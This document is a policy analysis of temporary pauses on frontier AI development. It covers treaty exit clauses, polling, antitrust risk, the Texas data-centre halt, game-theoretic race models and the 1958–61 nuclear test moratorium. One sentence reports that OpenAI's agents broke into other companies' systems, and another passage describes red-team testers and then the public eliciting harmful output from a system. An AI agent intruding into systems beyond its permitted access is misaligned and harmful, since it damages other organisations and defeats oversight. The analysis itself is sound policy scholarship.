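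Expert judgement could track the danger more closely. The members might appoint a council to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. Governments may dislike this because the council could weigh mass unemployment or loss of control differently than they do. They could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output.

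Even a narrow test can mislead. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing that private test had been the condition for ending a pause, the pause might have ended too soon.

Arms-control treaties often include an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a country leave if something outside the agreement threatens its vital interests. Finke's main example for AI is a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has now bought enough chips to match the largest training runs the agreement allows, and is starting to build a data centre to house them. He proposes four months' notice for leaving because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that. A member that gave notice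 when construction began would be free to resume by the time the data centre opened.

A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty and would fall at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. It may still be too long if members are slow to notice that a data centre is being built. If they discovered the construction after two months and gave notice that day, they would remain bound for two months after the data centre opened. The notice period may also need to change if companies learn to build faster. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

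A short notice period makes joining less risky, but it gives the other members little time to persuade a member that wants to leave to stay. Once one major country gives notice, the rest have reason to prepare to resume development as well.

An expiry date creates a similar problem, and developers know the date years in advance. Finke warns that developers who expect the members not to renew the agreement can use the final months to prepare for faster development. They could collect training data, test methods on small models and set up larger clusters without breaking a limit on large training runs. Suppose a developer moved half of its safety researchers to this work for the last three months of a one-year pause. It would lose an eighth of the year's safety research, even though the pause lasted the full year.

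Companies that want the limits to end also know the expiry date in advance, so they can save their lobbying money and arguments for the renewal vote.

The members could restrict the preparations too, but Finke points out that the agreement would then be harder to enforce. He also expects the limit on computing power to rise in steps, which would reduce the advantage of having a huge cluster ready on the first day. Making the end of the pause depend on a safety condition could also help, because developers would be less sure when to prepare and would have a reason to work on meeting the condition.

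### What the public and AI employees have asked for

Polls show broad support for slower AI development but provide little evidence about time limits. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

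In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents who held both views may have supported a joint slowdown, or may not have thought about the conflict between them.

Some poll questions come closer to describing a pause. YouGov found in April 2023 that 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe or that nobody should ever develop it, so the figure combines support for a conditional pause with support for a permanent ban. None of these polls asked similar groups about the same restriction with different lengths,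 which would be a better test of how a time limit affects support.

In July 2026, AI company employees made a more limited request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter had 1,224 signatories when the blogger thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society may need "the option to buy time".

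Signatories to this request commit to even less at the start than they would under a time limit, since they could support building the tools and later oppose using them. The request also attracted support inside the industry that the 2023 call for a six-month pause lacked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. But events since 2023 may explain the difference in support better than the milder request does. AI had become far more capable, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems earlier in July.

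### Responses from Washington and China

In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's call to slow frontier development. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep China out of global AI governance.

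A time limit does not resolve either objection. Trump was concerned about losing to China, and even a temporary pause can use up a lead. The Global Times objected to American companies writing rules that could lock in their advantage. If the Chinese government shared this concern, it would probably care more about who designed the pause and whether both countries had to stop than about when it ended.

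US officials have nevertheless imposed temporary restrictions on particular models in response to specific capabilities. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Officials did not have to stop the whole industry or negotiate with China, which may explain why they acted despite Trump's opposition to a general slowdown.

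### Antitrust limits on joint pauses

American AI companies could face antitrust challenges if they agreed with each other to pause without a government order. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn some types, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint AI pause could fall into this category because companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

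The risk depends on how the companies organise the pause:

- If each company decides for itself to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, and the auditor can trigger a pause after a failed safety test, the arrangement is easier to defend. A court might still object that one company's failed test restricts another company's products.
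- If the companies sign an agreement with each other, the legal risk is highest.

Inspections, duties to notify each other and penalties for leaving would make a joint pause more reliable. Felstead points out that these terms would also help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement. A short duration probably would not protect the companies, since they would still be promising to limit output.

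The companies might argue that the pause protects the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would make buildings less safe. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic AI risks. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of up to three times the harm.

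If Congress required companies to stop after a failed safety test, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop. A pause required by law is therefore the safest legally, but it needs a majority in Congress, and a time limit might help win votes. Clearer guidance from antitrust officials could also reduce the legal risk, though it would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

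### The Texas data-centre pause

Texas shows that a government can adopt a temporary halt quickly, and that much depends on the condition for ending it. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid and stopped new connection approvals until the audit was finished. He had previously welcomed the AI industry, but opposition to data centres had grown in both parties and he faced an election in November.

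On 21 September, Texas Governor Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. The order had no fixed end date, and permits were to resume after ERCOT completed its audit and state agencies reviewed the results, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Abbott did not need a legislative vote for the original halt or the extension.

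The permit halt was incomplete from the start. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The state environmental agency said it had suspended the permits in question, and it shut down the automated system that had been clearing applications.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until legislators passed stricter rules. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on communities, and the agency resumed issuing permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects but did not plan to report its findings until 10 December.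 Among medium-sized projects, 70 percent could not answer the questions about community impact, according to HeadTopics' *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*.

The permit halt therefore ended before anyone had published an answer to the question that prompted it. Officials considered data collection enough to end the halt, but campaigners had expected them to wait for the full audit. This looks like early abandonment, although the pressure came from domestic politics or the industry, not a foreign rival. Campaigners blamed the timing on the election, which is plausible but hard to prove.

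The November decision covered environmental permits, not the grid approvals that Abbott had stopped in August. As of 3 December, ERCOT was still completing the audit and planned to present it to the state's utility regulators on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six projects had indicated they were willing to publish their individual answers. Hinojosa takes office in January, so a new moratorium may follow soon after the old one. The temporary halt did not satisfy voters who wanted stricter rules, and investors now face more uncertainty than if the state had kept to a clear condition.

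### Easier to pass, or only easier to propose?

A time limit can remove a particular obstacle to adopting a measure, but the evidence does not show that temporary measures generally pass more easily. West Germany and Italy would not accept a nuclear treaty of unlimited duration, and the Senate's budget rules favoured a tax cut that expired. Nobody has shown that a time limit would remove a similarly specific obstacle to a general AI pause.

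Comparing how often temporary and permanent proposals pass would not settle whether time limits help adoption. Advocates may propose a temporary measure because they expect strong opposition, which would make temporary measures look harder to pass than they are. Legislators may also add expiry dates to bills that would have passed anyway. A fair comparison would need proposals that differ only in duration. Pollsters could run one cheaply by asking half of a sample about a six-month AI pause and the other half about a permanent limit, but support in a poll would not show whether a government would sign.

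## Why a pause is abandoned under competitive pressure

When a rival seems to be gaining, a company or government that has paused must decide quickly whether to resume, usually with poor information.

### The decision when a rival seems to gain

A developer halfway through the pause in the earlier worked example has already borne half of its total cost of 3, so finishing costs another 1.5. If the tests give results only at the end, finishing still brings the full gain of 4.8. The developer then hears that a rival is moving faster than expected.

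It rarely sees the rival's progress directly. A new model shows what the rival could do weeks or months ago, and a large chip order or a rumour from a former employee may mean very little. The developer's main fear is losing its lead for good, which the earlier example valued at 60. If waiting raises the chance of that by x, continuing is worthwhile only while

4.8 > 1.5 + 60 × x

This holds as long as x is below 5.5 percentage points. A pause can therefore look clearly worthwhile and still end because the developer's beliefs about its rival change slightly.

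Suppose the developer starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the rival is sprinting, and a sprint would add 12 percentage points to the chance of permanently losing the lead. The developer should resume once it is more than 46 percent sure that the rival is sprinting. Alarming reports turn up 80 percent of the time if the rival is sprinting and 30 percent of the time if it is not. One report raises the suspicion to 40 percent, so the developer keeps waiting. A second, independent report raises it to 64 percent, and the developer resumes, although there is still a 36 percent chance that the rival is not sprinting. If the second report only repeats the first, the suspicion should stay at 40 percent, but a worried developer may not notice that both came from the same source.

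A developer that resumes protects its lead but gives up the test results. In the example, nine models in ten are safe, so a manager who resumes without the results will usually appear to have been right. A manager who waits while a rival takes the lead has to explain the decision to shareholders or voters. In a joint pause, the pressure also grows over time, because each side has less time to respond to cheating as chips accumulate.

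### Promises that look worse when they fall due

A promise can be the best choice when someone makes it but not when the time comes to keep it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. Robert Strotz gave an early formal account in 1956, and *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) applies the idea to people who save too little. A person planning next year's budget weighs spending and saving properly. When the year arrives, they give later benefits only a fraction β of the weight those benefits had before, and spend more than planned.

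A pause follows the same pattern because the loss comes early and the gain comes late. A developer deciding in January whether to pause in July compares a gain of 4.8 with a loss of 3 and agrees to pause. In July the loss is immediate. If managers now give the later gain only 60 percent of its weight, they compare 2.88 with 3 and refuse. They would refuse at any weight (β) below 62.5 percent.

Patient governments can face the problem too, if they made the promise to influence someone else. A country may offer to pause so that its rival will pause. Once the rival has stopped, the promise has served its purpose, and the country may gain more by secretly advancing than by complying, as in Gan's game between two countries. Each country knows this about the other when they sign.

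Time inconsistency is different from changing a plan because of new information. A developer that finds its tests useless has a good reason to stop testing, and would have planned beforehand to stop in that case. But the two look much the same to an outsider, because in both cases the developer announces that circumstances have changed.

### What the chance of abandonment does to the value of a pause

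The worked example can include early abandonment directly. Let a be the chance that the developer resumes before the tests finish. If an abandoned pause reveals nothing and the developer pays the whole cost anyway, the gain from pausing over going ahead at once is

(1 − a) × p × q × (L − B) − c

With the earlier numbers, this is (1 − a) × 4.8 − 3, so the pause is worthwhile only if a is below 37.5 percent.

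Abandoning a pause early usually saves some of the cost, because the chips and staff return to their normal work sooner. If a share s of the cost c is saved, the limit on a becomes 1.8 / (4.8 − 3s), so saving half the cost raises the limit to about 55 percent. The table also includes the case where the tests have produced half of their expected findings by the time the developer resumes.

| Chance of abandonment | Whole cost paid | Half the cost saved | Half the cost saved, half the findings in |
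|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| 37.5% | 0 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| 50% | −0.60 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 75% | −1.80 | −0.68 | 1.13 |
| 100% | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the pause is worthwhile even if the developer is certain to abandon it. Researchers who doubt that a pause will last should therefore run the most informative tests first. This helps only if the developer would still cancel a dangerous model based on the early results, which is doubtful for a company that is already giving in to pressure.

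Abandoning a pause can also cause further harm, such as the faster race that Karnofsky fears after a failed ban. Suppose this harm adds a loss of 3, while restarting early avoids half the pause's original loss. The pause is then worthwhile only if a, the probability of abandonment, is below about 29 percent.

A longer pause gives more opportunities to abandon it. If the chance of abandonment is 5 percent each month, a six-month pause has a 26 percent chance of ending early and a 12-month pause has a 46 percent chance. If nothing else in the example changed with length, nine months would be the longest pause worth starting.

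Adding participants has a similar effect if one departure ends the pause for everyone. If each party independently has a 20 percent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is 36 percent with two parties, just under the 37.5 percent limit, and 49 percent with three. With five companies that each have a 10 percent chance of leaving, it is 41 percent.

### When racing and restraint can both last

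These calculations treat a as a fixed number, but a party's decision to stay depends on what it expects the others to do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, where a firm's full speed is 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the hazard can grow with the distance above it. Stopping doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the threshold takes time to catch up.

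Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A firm deciding whether to race or to keep pace with the threshold compares the danger with the extra profit growth, and that growth depends on the rival:

- If both firms race instead of keeping pace, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit.
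- If the rival is racing in any case, a firm that races too gains the full (1 − g) × α.

These two amounts separate three regions. The "effective hazard" measures the danger of racing as the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount as that danger does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to change while the other keeps its own. The regions below use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, from one of the paper's examples.

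| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing by both firms |

Critics and supporters of a pause can both be right in the middle region. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms that start at the threshold each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever, so pacing is worth 16 percent more to both. But if each expects the other to race, racing is still its best response. A rumour or a new chief executive could therefore end the slowdown, with no change in the danger or in anyone's profits.

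A leader can benefit from slowing down even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, where a firm at full speed advances by 1 in each unit of time. If the leader keeps pace with the threshold while its rival catches up, and the rival then races, the leader's payoff is 0.3396. This is about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing at once. If the rival instead joins in the restraint after catching up, the leader receives 0.3699. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will reciprocate.

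| Leader's initial lead | Chance of reciprocation it needs |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 48% |
| 0.30 | It would not slow down at once even if certain |

In this model, a large lead makes a leader less willing to pause, because it expects to give up the whole lead. A large lead also lets the leader pause for longer before a rival overtakes it, which is why it is often seen as the best condition for a pause.

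In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then stop until safety or the rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they pause together if they are not too far above the threshold, and then advance as the threshold rises. If they are too far above it, waiting would expose them to danger for so long that they race instead. Firms that could have sustained restraint early on may therefore be unable to do so later.

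Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. With a constant hazard above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the first boundary from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second from 1.0 to 0.2. A government that wants a pause to last could therefore pay for safety research as well as inspections.

### Hidden progress and the threat to resume

Firms in the middle region can also hold each other to a slowdown by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat works only if each firm can restart quickly, so the ease of restarting that critics see as a weakness can also deter cheating. In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately, so neither punishes an innocent rival. If firms could misjudge each other, a false alarm would permanently end a pause that both were keeping.

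AI companies usually have stronger models internally than the public can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that abandons joint pacing can race unseen for the length of the lag, and its rival can't fully close the resulting gap afterwards. In the middle region, joint pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

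Firms can tolerate a much longer lag when the danger is greater. For a constant hazard and the payoffs used above, the longest tolerable lag is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.09 units of time at 0.6, and 0.61 at 0.9. From 1.0 upwards any lag is tolerable, because each firm would keep to the safe speed whatever its rival did. The units do not convert into months, but in this model firms facing a moderate danger need much faster information about each other than firms facing an extreme one. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

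In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can never restart after stopping. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If they find out slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, both race until disaster. If they have moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

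When trust is moderate, faster detection can make early stopping harder before it makes it easier. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. The advantage of waiting disappears only when detection becomes fast enough. The executives' public statements fit this pattern. Fudenberg and Koh quote Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

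In both models, firms agree on how dangerous each level of capability is. In practice, developers often pause because they do not know how dangerous a level is. Two companies with the same intentions could disagree about the safety threshold, and each might mistake the other's confidence for cheating.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe whichever of them deployed it. Let s be the probability that the system is safe, V the prize, D the damage to each country from a catastrophe, and I the cost of deploying. The payoffs are:

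deploying first = s × V − (1 − s) × D − I

coming second = −(1 − s) × D

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a country's comparison of them. Deploying first is better whenever s × V is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

For example, let s = 0.8, V = 40, D = 200 and I = 10. Deploying first is worth −18 and coming second is worth −40, so each country deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here 12.5 to 62.5, the "suicide region". If the damage doubles to 400, the upper end of the range rises to 112.5.

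In this model, therefore, warning shots (serious accidents that fall short of a global catastrophe) do not slow the race. They may convince both countries that D is larger, but D no longer affects the comparison. A warning shot can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own system is safer. If a country gives its own system a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's 0.7, letting the rival go first adds an expected loss of 20 when D is 200 and 40 when D is 400.

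Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave these payoffs unchanged. Regulators could change the payoffs by making a developer deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or the countries could change them by agreeing to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need to receive 44 percent of the prize for the race to reach the socially best outcome. Reliable monitoring could also help while a rival is clearly far from success, but near the end it might lead the country that is behind to deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

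The comparison leaves out the outcome that a pause is meant to produce, in which neither country deploys. If that outcome is worth zero, it is better for both than the −18 from deploying first. A country that sees a chance x that its rival will also hold back should wait if

x > (s × V − I) / ((1 − s) × D)

A competitor needs to be 55 percent confident that its rival will also hold back when the danger, D, is 200, but only 27.5 percent confident when D is 400. If joint restraint is possible, then, a greater danger makes it easier to sustain, and a warning shot could help. Tan deliberately excludes this case, arguing that a rival in a race already under way will keep accelerating by default.

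### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

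The table applies their formulas to two equally advanced states. "Winner takes all" means the loser gets nothing even if the winner's system is safe.

| Assumptions | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, race harder to predict | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

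In the third column, the result depends on what each state expects the other to do, as in the middle region of the two-firm model. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust, because both states prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone.

The outcome is different when one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning a race on equal terms, both states race when C is below about 1.4 and both pause when it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the follower races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent, but the leader prefers that to adding to the risk of a catastrophe. Critics of a unilateral pause fear this outcome, in which a responsible leader gives a less careful rival a better chance of winning.

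These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, since C could then be far above 10. But governments act on what they believe, and Roussel and colleagues have only indirect evidence that concern is growing, such as polls, expert statements and new safety institutes. The assumed 15 percent risk is based loosely on surveys of researchers. At 5 percent, a joint pause between evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race would be stable only if C were at least 2.9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

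The model is also of little use for studying early abandonment, because each state chooses only once and so can't pause, watch its rival for six months, and then reconsider.

### Where the two conclusions part

The models disagree because they differ in what a country can achieve by waiting. In Tan's model, waiting only affects who deploys first, and the danger is the same either way. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses reduces the danger whenever it wins, and if both pause the danger disappears. A joint pause can be stable in their model even when the winner takes everything, so the size of the winner's gain does not explain the disagreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can also see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if the rival does not.

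Tan's assumption seems too strong for a mid-development pause of a few months. Companies can observe at least some of what their rivals do, and a rival does not win everything by continuing for a month. The assumption fits better at the very end of a race, if the first deployment would decide the winner. In that case, pauses are least reliable just before the most dangerous step, which is when supporters of a "surgical pause" would want one.

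The models give more similar results for moderate danger. In all of them, restraint fails if people think a catastrophe is unlikely or not much worse than losing the race. A pause agreed during a scare could therefore collapse once the scare fades, even if the danger has not changed.

### The case for rules that can bend

The work on savings gives a reason not to forbid lifting a pause altogether, even if easy lifting makes it fragile. Amador and colleagues consider a person who is tempted to overspend but may also need money for reasons nobody else can observe. Removing all choice prevents overspending but leaves the person unable to respond to an emergency, while full freedom allows both. Under certain conditions on how needs are distributed, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, with free choice above it.

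When there are only two levels of need, whether the best rule allows more spending in an emergency depends on how far apart the levels are. Suppose money is worth twice as much in an emergency as in ordinary times. If the person later gives future benefits at least half their proper weight, the best rule allows the extra spending. If temptation pushes that weight below half, the best rule sets the same limit for both cases, because the person would otherwise claim an emergency every time.

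A government that says it has secret intelligence about a rival's AI programme is in a similar position, because other governments can't check whether it is telling the truth. An AI agreement could copy the minimum-saving rule by setting a short period during which nobody may resume development, or a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Each party would decide the rest for itself.

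Another compromise is to penalise early exit. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected part of the original analysis and showed that the best rule can involve "money burning" in more cases than that analysis had allowed. The person gets more freedom but must give up resources, to nobody's benefit, which makes false claims of need less attractive. For a pause, the equivalent is a deposit that a developer loses if it resumes early. In the halfway example, the developer resumes when waiting adds more than 5.5 points to the chance of losing its lead for good. A deposit of 3 raises that limit to 10.5 points. This makes a rumour less likely to end the pause, though a serious threat still can. The deposit would also make some developers less willing to join.

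Amador and colleagues assume that someone always enforces the rule, so their result doesn't show that people break rigid rules. The argument that they do rests on how weak enforcement is between companies and countries. Nobody could stop the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests in 1961, and Anthropic was free to drop its own pledge to pause. If a rule has no exit, a party that feels threatened has to either obey it completely or break it, and if it breaks the rule, its rivals have no terms left to rely on. With an agreed exit, the same party could give notice, resume limited work and leave inspections in place. Some parties would also refuse to accept a rule without an exit in the first place, as West Germany and Italy did with a permanent nuclear treaty.

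### Telling justified lifting from collapse

Most models in the worked example are safe, so even an unjustified restart would usually end well. The reasons for lifting the pause and the information available at the time are better evidence of whether the decision was justified than the outcome.

A real advance by a rival can be a good reason to resume, because a developer then loses more by waiting and the original calculation may no longer favour the pause. But developers have an interest in exaggerating such advances, so the terms of the pause should specify beforehand what kind of advance would justify resuming and who would confirm it. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify a person's needs, a contract could depend on them directly and the conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear. Similarly, if inspectors could check a rival's data centres,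 the terms of a pause could depend on what they found, which would remove much of the same conflict.

| What to look at | Justified lifting | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| The question behind the pause | Tests have answered it, or shown that more time will not help | It is still open, and more time would help |
| The rival's advance | An outsider has confirmed it | It rests on rumour or the developer's own claims |
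| The conditions for resuming | The parties wrote them before the news arrived | Someone rewrote them afterwards |
| The restart | Work resumes only as far as the reason requires, and testing continues | Everything resumes at full speed |

The hardest case is a confirmed advance that nobody thought to include in the terms. The developer can redo the original calculation with a new estimate of what it would lose by pausing, and publish it so that others can see whether the pause would still have been worthwhile. If it would have been, a developer that resumes is giving way to pressure. If not, resuming may be sensible even though the question is still open, but the developer should expect its rivals to doubt its next promise to pause.

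## How earlier moratoria ended

Governments, scientists and companies have called temporary halts in several other fields. A moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed after almost three years, and the Soviet Union gave up a later one when the United States would not join. Three pauses in biology ended once officials or scientists had agreed on rules. Pauses on whaling and on police use of face recognition continued past the review or end date promised at the start.

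### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain also stopped testing. The talks had to settle whether each side could detect the other's secret tests well enough for a permanent ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a physicist who helped run the American tests.

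The Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November 1958. Four days later, Eisenhower (1958) complained about these tests in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. Under the terms of his offer, they freed the United States to resume testing, but he kept the halt in place. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended it by two months, to 31 December, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, as Time reported.

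American officials disagreed about what should happen after that date. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume testing because the country could not "afford to fall behind", according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. John McCone, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for the weapons, opposed even a month-to-month extension, according to Press' *U.S. A-TEST BAN* (1959). He feared that an indefinite halt would hold back work on small nuclear weapons. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed continuing the moratorium week to week while telling the public that the United States reserved the right to test.

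Eisenhower chose something close to Herter's proposal. On 29 December 1959, he announced that the moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States would then be "free to resume" testing, but promised to give notice first (Eisenhower, 1959, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The American pledge lasted 14 months. Neither side tested for another 20 months, although the United States had promised only to give notice and the Soviet Union only not to be the first to resume.

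France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had carried out four tests by the end of April 1961. Its programme was tiny next to the American and Soviet ones, but France was an American ally. Soviet officials argued that the West could benefit from French tests, and this gave them a justification for abandoning their promise not to test.

On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later and set off 45 explosions in 65 days, by Ogle's count. President John F. Kennedy said in a speech, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared these tests for many months while negotiating. The halt was clearly abandoned early, because the negotiators had still not agreed on inspections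 after 353 sessions.

The military harm to the United States was real but limited. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though Soviet laboratories could use the results for two or three years. The Soviet Union had by then carried out 30 tests of about one megaton (a million tons of TNT) or more, compared with 20 American ones before the moratorium. American laboratories had also developed some 30 weapons during the halt without fully testing them, according to Time's *The Atom*.

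### What happened to American test readiness

The United States kept much more of its ability to test in Nevada than in the Pacific. Researchers in Nevada spent the moratorium on related projects, such as detecting underground explosions, developing nuclear rockets and planning to use nuclear explosives for excavation. Their contractors built eight or ten sites that could hold full-scale underground tests. Most of the experienced test staff stayed at the laboratories, and some contractors moved their own staff to other work. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place ten days later.

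Ogle's account makes this restart look less impressive. According to an August planning paper, perhaps four tests could produce reliable measurements, and some cable would arrive one to four months late. Officials then told the laboratories that meeting a target date of 14 September mattered more than collecting data. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that in the unanimous opinion of his senior staff, the procedure "appears insane".

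The US government had avoided visible preparations for nuclear tests for fear of seeming to negotiate in bad faith. In July 1961, after reporters had toured the Nevada site and written about new tunnels, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to reconsider its limits on construction. The AEC refused because it was under orders to do nothing the press could pick up. The Soviet government could prepare in secret, so the pause left it readier to resume testing than the United States.

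The United States government disbanded its task force in the Pacific, where it had tested its largest weapons in the atmosphere, and dismantled most of the test site. It did not resume atmospheric tests there until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed its own. Several high-altitude tests then failed. In July a rocket burned on its launch pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium, and that test succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in October. Lost experience may have contributed to these failures, but rockets of that period often failed anyway.

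The four colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death concluded that a country can resume quickly only if its key people and equipment stay busy with closely related work. They had worked in the test programme and opposed a lasting ban, so they had a reason to stress the damage the moratorium did. But the contrast between Nevada and the Pacific supports their conclusion. A paused AI developer whose engineers keep running and testing models is more like Nevada than the Pacific.

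### From the collapse to the 1963 treaty

In his March 1962 speech, Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. He also offered to cancel the coming atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union signed a treaty with inspections before late April, but it did not sign.

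Kennedy still used short pauses to help negotiations. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests during a round of talks while keeping the test programme ready to resume (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The talks stalled, and the tests restarted in February. In June he promised to hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

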